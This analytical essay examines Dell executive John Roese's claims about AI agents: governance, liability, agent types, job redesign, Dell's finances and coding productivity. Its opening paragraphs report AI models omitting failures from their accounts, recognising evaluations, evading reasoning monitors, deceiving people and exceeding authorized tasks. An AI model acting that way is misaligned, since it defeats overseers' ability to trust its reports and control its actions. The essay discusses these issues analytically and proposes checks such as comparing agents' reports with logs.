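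OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which supports Roese's belief in written processes. A company could tell every agent to list what it was unable to do, and could check that list against the records of failed requests on its MCP servers. Identity and access controls show who acted, but only this comparison can show whether the agent's list is true. So observability is more important than Roese's brief mentions suggest, provided someone uses the records.

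According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The training-wheels approach assumes that an agent which behaves well under close supervision will behave much the same with less of it. If a model can tell the two situations apart, good behaviour in a controlled environment is weaker evidence of how it will behave with less supervision. Unannounced checks on real work and some permanent constraints would help.

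Agents may also do more than people have authorized. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Dell's identity and policy controls are well suited to stopping an agent that tries to access data outside its job, but they would do less about one that deceives people about work it was allowed to do.

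None of these tests involved Dell's agents, which also have knowledge graphs and written processes. But Dell's agents depend on language models too, and Roese recommends the most advanced models for the hardest work.

### Two meanings of governance

Roese chose "governance" as his word for 2026 and meant two things by it. The first is internal governance, or how a company selects and controls its AI projects. He contrasts this with "governance free AI", in which everyone gets a tool and the company hopes for the best. He told Krohn that some consulting firms had been sued because staff used AI to write material for governments. He may have been thinking of Deloitte, which in October 2025 agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. That case involved a refund rather than a lawsuit, but it fits his description of a "governance breakdown".

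The second meaning is external regulation, which he called "a disaster". He said over a thousand jurisdictions were telling him what to do "without talking to each other", sometimes with conflicting rules. He wants governments to reduce the number of separate regulations or coordinate them. He thought frameworks from the European Union and NIST, the US standards institute, could provide some common ground, but admitted he had no good answer. For now, he advises companies to avoid highly regulated uses and start with easier ones.

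The complaint is partly fair, because a company that sells in many countries can put a lot of effort into complying with different rules without making anyone safer. But Roese did not say how many of the thousand jurisdictions have rules about AI, or give an example of two whose rules conflict. His advice also shows regulation having some of the effect lawmakers presumably wanted, since it steers companies away from giving agents sensitive work before those companies have experience with simpler tasks. Dell would also benefit from lighter rules, because its customers could then buy AI equipment for more purposes.

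Neither meaning settles what happens after a well-chosen, lawful project goes wrong.

### Who answers when an agent does harm?

Roese does not appear to have said publicly who should be liable for harm an agent causes, or whether every agent should have a named human owner. His closest remark came in spring 2025, when he described how a person would use a team of agents: "I'm a human and I'm responsible for something very complex". He meant that the person divides up a job and delegates the parts, and he did not say that the person would be liable for the damage if an agent failed.

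Dell's other statements go a little further. Burke argues that companies are accountable for the agents they deploy and should govern them as software. Dell's *Principles for Ethical AI* call for human oversight to avoid bad outcomes and validate decisions. An older version put periodic review by internal and external professionals under the heading "Accountable". Such reviews may prevent harm, but they don't determine who is liable when it occurs.

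Burke's position is consistent with an early case about a simpler system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that lets an agent send quotes should probably expect similar treatment if a customer relies on a wrong one.

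Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) observes that AI will inevitably cause some harm because its decisions are imperfect, and asks whether developers and deployers should be liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) treats the question as one of delegation, in which a principal hands work to an agent. In the hospital's case, Dell's agent might promise a delivery date that it got from a supplier's agent, which runs on a third company's model. If the laptops arrive late, the hospital will seek compensation from Dell. Whether Dell can recover its loss depends on its contracts and on whether it can prove which agent introduced the error.

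Roese's technical controls would provide evidence needed in such a dispute, namely a reliable identity for each agent and a record of its messages. They would be more useful if each identity were also linked to a responsible person. This takes some planning when agents can bring in other agents, as they could in Dell's 1,600-agent experiment. An agent brought in by another agent has no obvious human owner unless the company assigns one in advance, for instance by making whoever started the task responsible for every agent that joins it.

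## How agents and people would divide the work

A company can more easily decide who is accountable for an agent when it knows exactly which work it has handed over. Roese thinks discussions of AI and employment often go wrong because people use "job" and "work" interchangeably. He told Jackson that a job is a container of work that a person performs, work is a series of tasks, and a task is a single action. For a Dell seller, preparing the hospital's quote is one piece of work within the job, and looking up the stock of laptops is a task.

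Roese concludes that an agent takes over some of the work in a job but not the job itself, and the person keeps the rest of the work. He had spoken more loosely in spring 2025, when he told the Super Data Science Podcast that some people in narrow jobs might stop doing them "because agents can absorb them".

### Four kinds of agent

In June 2026 Roese explained to theCUBE how Dell had arrived at its types of agent. His team plotted every use of agents it had built so far on two axes, the complexity of the work and the autonomy of the agent. An agent with little autonomy mostly follows rules, while one with a lot can reason and find its own approach. The uses fell into four clusters:

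| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple work** | Productivity agents do small tasks for one person, such as booking travel | Hygiene agents do upkeep for the company, such as correcting customer records |
| **Complex work** | Coordination agents make sure that a defined process happens properly | Expert agents do skilled work, such as preparing quotes or developing software |

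After Roese spoke at Dell's 2026 conference, TechTarget published a different list, which separated hygiene agents from agents that do simple work autonomously and left out expert agents. The interview with theCUBE is the better guide because Roese goes through all four clusters there in his own words.

Productivity agents fit badly with his complaint about agent washing. One of his examples of what they do is summarizing a document, which a chatbot does whenever someone asks. If autonomy defines an agent, much of the bottom-left of his chart probably doesn't qualify.

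The types are still useful to engineers. Dell built a hygiene agent to clean up customer records, then reused the architecture with different data for its inventory of IT systems. Roese says the first agent of a type is hard to build and the next thousand are mostly configuration. Expert agents remain the hardest to build, though he expects them to take over more skilled work as they improve.

### The 6,400 job descriptions

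Dell then asked whether the same categories described human work. It gave a set of agents 6,400 of its job descriptions and definitions of the four types, and asked them to estimate how much of each type every job contained. The agents reported that some work fitted none of the four. Roese calls this the "human element", meaning empathy, personal relationships and communication between people. With that added, every job contained at least three types of work.

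The jobs included flying Dell's company jets, and only 38% of the pilots' work counted as expert. Roese told Jackson that every job had some work agents could probably do, but that "no job could be completely replaced with a single agent". He estimated that the classification was about 80% accurate.

He did not explain how Dell measured that accuracy, and classification errors make a figure like 38% less precise than it looks. If the agents misclassified a fifth of all work and their mistakes were spread evenly over the other four types, a job that appeared to be 38% expert would really be about 44% expert.

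A bigger weakness is that job descriptions list what employers expect, which may differ a lot from how people spend their days, so they can't show how many hours a company would save. Dell had better evidence about its sellers because it studied how they spent their working time before building their assistant. Doing that for 6,400 jobs would cost far more, and the descriptions are a reasonable place to start.

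The finding that no agent can replace a whole job also follows partly from the definitions. Roese defines the human element as work that agents don't do, so a job that includes any of it can't be fully replaced, whatever the data show. He may be right that companies will want people to sell to large customers, but the classification relies on this assumption and does not test it.

The words "single agent" also matter because Roese's own design for difficult work is an ensemble of agents. A hygiene agent, a coordination agent and a few expert agents might together cover everything in a job except the human element. Even one agent may do more than one kind of work. Roese told theCUBE that agents are "polymorphic", meaning that one that coordinates a team today could do productivity work tomorrow.

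### Upkeep and coordination

Roese says Dell's "big 'aha' moment" came when it noticed that agents could do work nobody was doing. He told ITPro about a private hospital in Britain that struggled to keep its database of doctors' specialties up to date. The hospital could ask doctors to spend hours on forms or hire people to update the records, but neither was worth the money. An agent could keep checking the records in the background.

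If a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a record, each check costs $5. A hospital that gains only $1 from each correct record won't have clerks check them. If an agent can check a record for ten cents, the hospital gains 90 cents and no clerk loses any work. This is the strongest example for Roese's view that agents need not displace people, but it holds only if the agent is accurate, because one that assigns a surgeon the wrong specialty could easily cost the hospital more than it saves.

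Coordination agents were the other surprise. Dell connected an agent to a team's messages and told it to make sure the team finished its task. The agent is always on and can notice when someone has missed a step. Dell has used such agents in factories to check that products are built correctly. It was also exploring their use when one salesperson hands a customer over to another, a process Roese says "always breaks down". He blames "human entropy", meaning that large processes depend on people's willingness to work well together.

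This partly reverses the arrangement Roese described in spring 2025, in which a person divided up a complex job and delegated the parts to agents. Now an agent may also remind the person to do their part. People still choose the goal and define the process in Roese's scheme, and a coordination agent has little autonomy. That makes it more like a persistent project assistant than a boss, although ITPro's headline suggested that agents could end up managing humans.

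Roese told theCUBE that one agent might coordinate thousands of people, but that most agents don't belong in an organization chart any more than a word processor does. He makes an exception for "concierge" agents, which deal with people on behalf of the other systems. Employees may not see a coordination agent as just another tool, because unlike a word processor, it reads a team's messages and follows up with people who are late. A company that uses coordination agents has to decide who can overrule them and whether managers may use the agents' records to judge staff.

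### Fewer people or different jobs?

Roese accepts that moving work to agents will change every job. If agents take over 70% of a job, the person is left with the other 30% and a lot of empty time, so the company has to redesign the job. He said the company may need fewer or more people for the new job. This is more careful than his statement in the same interview that agents are not in the business of taking jobs.

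If agents take over 40% of the work of 100 people, the remaining work would occupy 60 people full time. The company could employ only those 60, or keep all 100 and give them more expert work, if it has enough of that work and they can do it. It could also keep all 100 by selling more of the same product, but sales would have to rise by two thirds. In Roese's example, where people lose 70% of their work, sales would have to more than triple.

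The job analysis can't show which of these will happen, because that depends on demand, wages and what managers choose. Some jobs are also hard to divide. A jet needs its pilots for the whole flight even if most of their work doesn't require expertise, so agents could take over much of the paperwork without reducing the number of pilots Dell needs.

Roese also expects new occupations. He described several to the Super Data Science Podcast:

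- A **software composer** decides what a program should do and how to structure it, while AI writes the code.
- An **AI explainer** helps people understand what an AI system has found, such as a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease.
- A **thermal plumber** combines computer engineering with thermodynamics to keep clusters of AI processors cool.

Roese thought construction would create the most jobs, because somebody has to build the data centres. These forecasts are plausible, but he gave no numbers to compare with the jobs that might disappear, and he acknowledged that there won't be many thermal plumbers. Genetic counsellors already do much of what he wants from an AI explainer, and a software composer sounds a lot like a software architect. Some of these are probably existing jobs with a different mix of work, which fits his theory better than new occupations would.

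Roese told Jackson that young people are "incredibly nervous" because others tell them there will be no jobs. He thinks the warnings are extreme and have no real basis. He advises young people to find a mentor with deep expertise and develop interpersonal skills quickly. But beginners often learn a profession by doing its simpler work, which agents are likely to take first.

Some evidence supports the worry. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Other causes are hard to rule out, and the result is far short of "no jobs", but it suggests that the harm may fall mainly on people who have not yet acquired the expertise Roese recommends.

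### Dell's revenue, costs and staff

Roese's best-known evidence is Dell's financial results. He told the Super Data Science Podcast in December 2025 that in the results reported in March 2025, revenue had grown by $10 billion while "absolute cost declined by 4%". He said it was the first time in Dell's 41 years that revenue had grown without costs growing too.

Dell Technologies' annual report (2026) covers the year in question (fiscal 2025) and the years before and after it. In the table, total costs are the cost of what Dell sold plus its operating expenses. The earlier headcounts come from Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*.

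| Fiscal year, ending around 31 January | Revenue | Operating expenses | Total costs | Employees at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $88.4 billion | $15.7 billion | $83.0 billion | 120,000 |
| 2025 | $95.6 billion | $15.0 billion | $89.3 billion | 108,000 |
| 2026 | $113.5 billion | $14.6 billion | $105.4 billion | 97,000 |

Dell's revenue grew by $7.1 billion in fiscal 2025, not $10 billion. The 4% fall was only in operating expenses, which cover selling, administration and research. Total costs rose by almost 8%, nearly as fast as revenue, because Dell had to buy components for the extra machines it sold.

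Nearly all the new revenue came from products. According to Quartr's *Dell Technologies (DELL) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Dell shipped $9.8 billion of AI servers that year, more than the entire increase in revenue. Customers were buying equipment for their own AI and would have wanted much of it even if Dell's sellers had no AI assistant. Despite the extra sales, Dell's gross margin on products, meaning revenue minus the cost of making them, rose by only $21 million.

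Lower operating expenses account for about three quarters of the $826 million rise in operating profit. Dell cut its workforce by about 12,000 people that year and recorded $0.7 billion in severance costs. Reuters reported that the company was also limiting outside hiring and reorganizing staff to save money. AI may have helped Dell manage with fewer people, but the accounts don't separate its effect from ordinary cost-cutting. Roese credits a combination of "people, process and technology".

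The timing makes a large effect from AI less likely. Roese said in April 2025 that Dell had "just finished" Dell Sales Chat around the end of the fiscal year, so the assistant can't have done much for sales in the preceding twelve months. Dell's other AI tools had more time to have an effect, but hardly any were agents.

Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* gives a headcount of 133,000 for 2023. Dell therefore lost 36,000 employees, or 27%, in three years, steadily at about 10% a year. Most of that decline came before Dell put all four of its priority projects into production, and all of it came before Dell relied much on agents. It would be wrong to blame agents for these cuts or to use the savings as evidence of what agents can do.

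Roese told ITPro that Dell now employs more salespeople because it needs fewer people behind the scenes. This can be true even though Dell's total headcount has fallen, and it shows that both outcomes in the example of 100 people can occur in the same company.

Dell did become more productive in one sense. Gross margin per employee, using year-end headcount, rose by about a third between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. This is a fairer measure than revenue per employee, which expensive AI servers inflate, but the increase combines the effects of AI tools, staff cuts and a boom in demand. Roese's claim that Dell's AI projects return 10 to 30 times their cost would be more useful evidence if he explained how Dell calculates the return.

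### How much faster is coding?

Dell's executives give very different productivity figures. Roese cites gains of 20% to 30% from coding assistants and a hundredfold "in some cases" from agents. In December 2026 his colleague Arthur Lewis told theCUBE that generative AI had brought gains of 40% to 50%, which had since become "8-10x", as Albertson reported. Lewis may have meant a wider range of work, and Roese was describing the best cases, but the tenfold gap suggests that they are not using the same measure.

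Making a whole engineering organization 100 times as productive is much harder than making coding 100 times faster. Suppose coding takes 40% of product development time, and specification, testing, review and approval take the rest. If agents make coding 100 times faster, the whole project still takes about 60% as long as before, and engineers finish about 1.7 times as much work. Agents would have to speed up every other stage as much as coding to reach a hundredfold gain overall. That may be possible for a small new program with few approvals, but it is much less likely for storage software that thousands of customers already depend on.

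Dell's accounts aren't enough to answer this question. Research and development spending rose 3% in fiscal 2026, but Dell may have got much more software for that money, and the fiscal year ended before the shift to coding agents that Roese described in mid-2026.

Independent experiments have found smaller effects. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). With AI the developers took 19% longer, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their organization, METR, reported in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) that developers who returned for a later study seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, with a wide margin of error. The true gain may have been larger, because some developers avoided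 tasks they might have had to do without AI.

Coding agents have improved greatly since these experiments, so the results don't set an upper limit on what Dell's engineers can do now. The more lasting lesson is that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, which is a good reason to ask how Dell measured its gains.

### Results at other companies

Roese cites an MIT finding that 95% of AI projects fail, and says the successful companies concentrate on a few projects. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by researchers at MIT's Project NANDA, who reported that 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached production. So about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot reached production, which is a low rate but much higher than 5%.

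Companies were also slow to adopt agents. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people, 23% said their organization was scaling up agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. In any single function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 10% said their organization was scaling them up. These results support Roese's admission at the end of 2025 that autonomous work had not fully arrived. Adoption has probably grown since.

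Companies abandon many AI projects. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025), in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. More recently, ITPro reported that three quarters of companies had paused or halted agents in customer service. A pause is not always a failure, and Roese recommends dropping weak experiments, but these companies had already deployed their agents.

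Roese blames such disappointments on companies that add agents without reorganizing. In the October 2026 interview that Faye reported, he said that using agents means "redistributing work between people and machines". McKinsey's survey gives this some support. The companies that gained most from AI were nearly three times as likely as the others to have fundamentally redesigned how they work. The survey can't show that the redesign caused the gains, since well-run companies may be better at both. A company could test the idea by giving the same agents to two similar teams and reorganizing only one.
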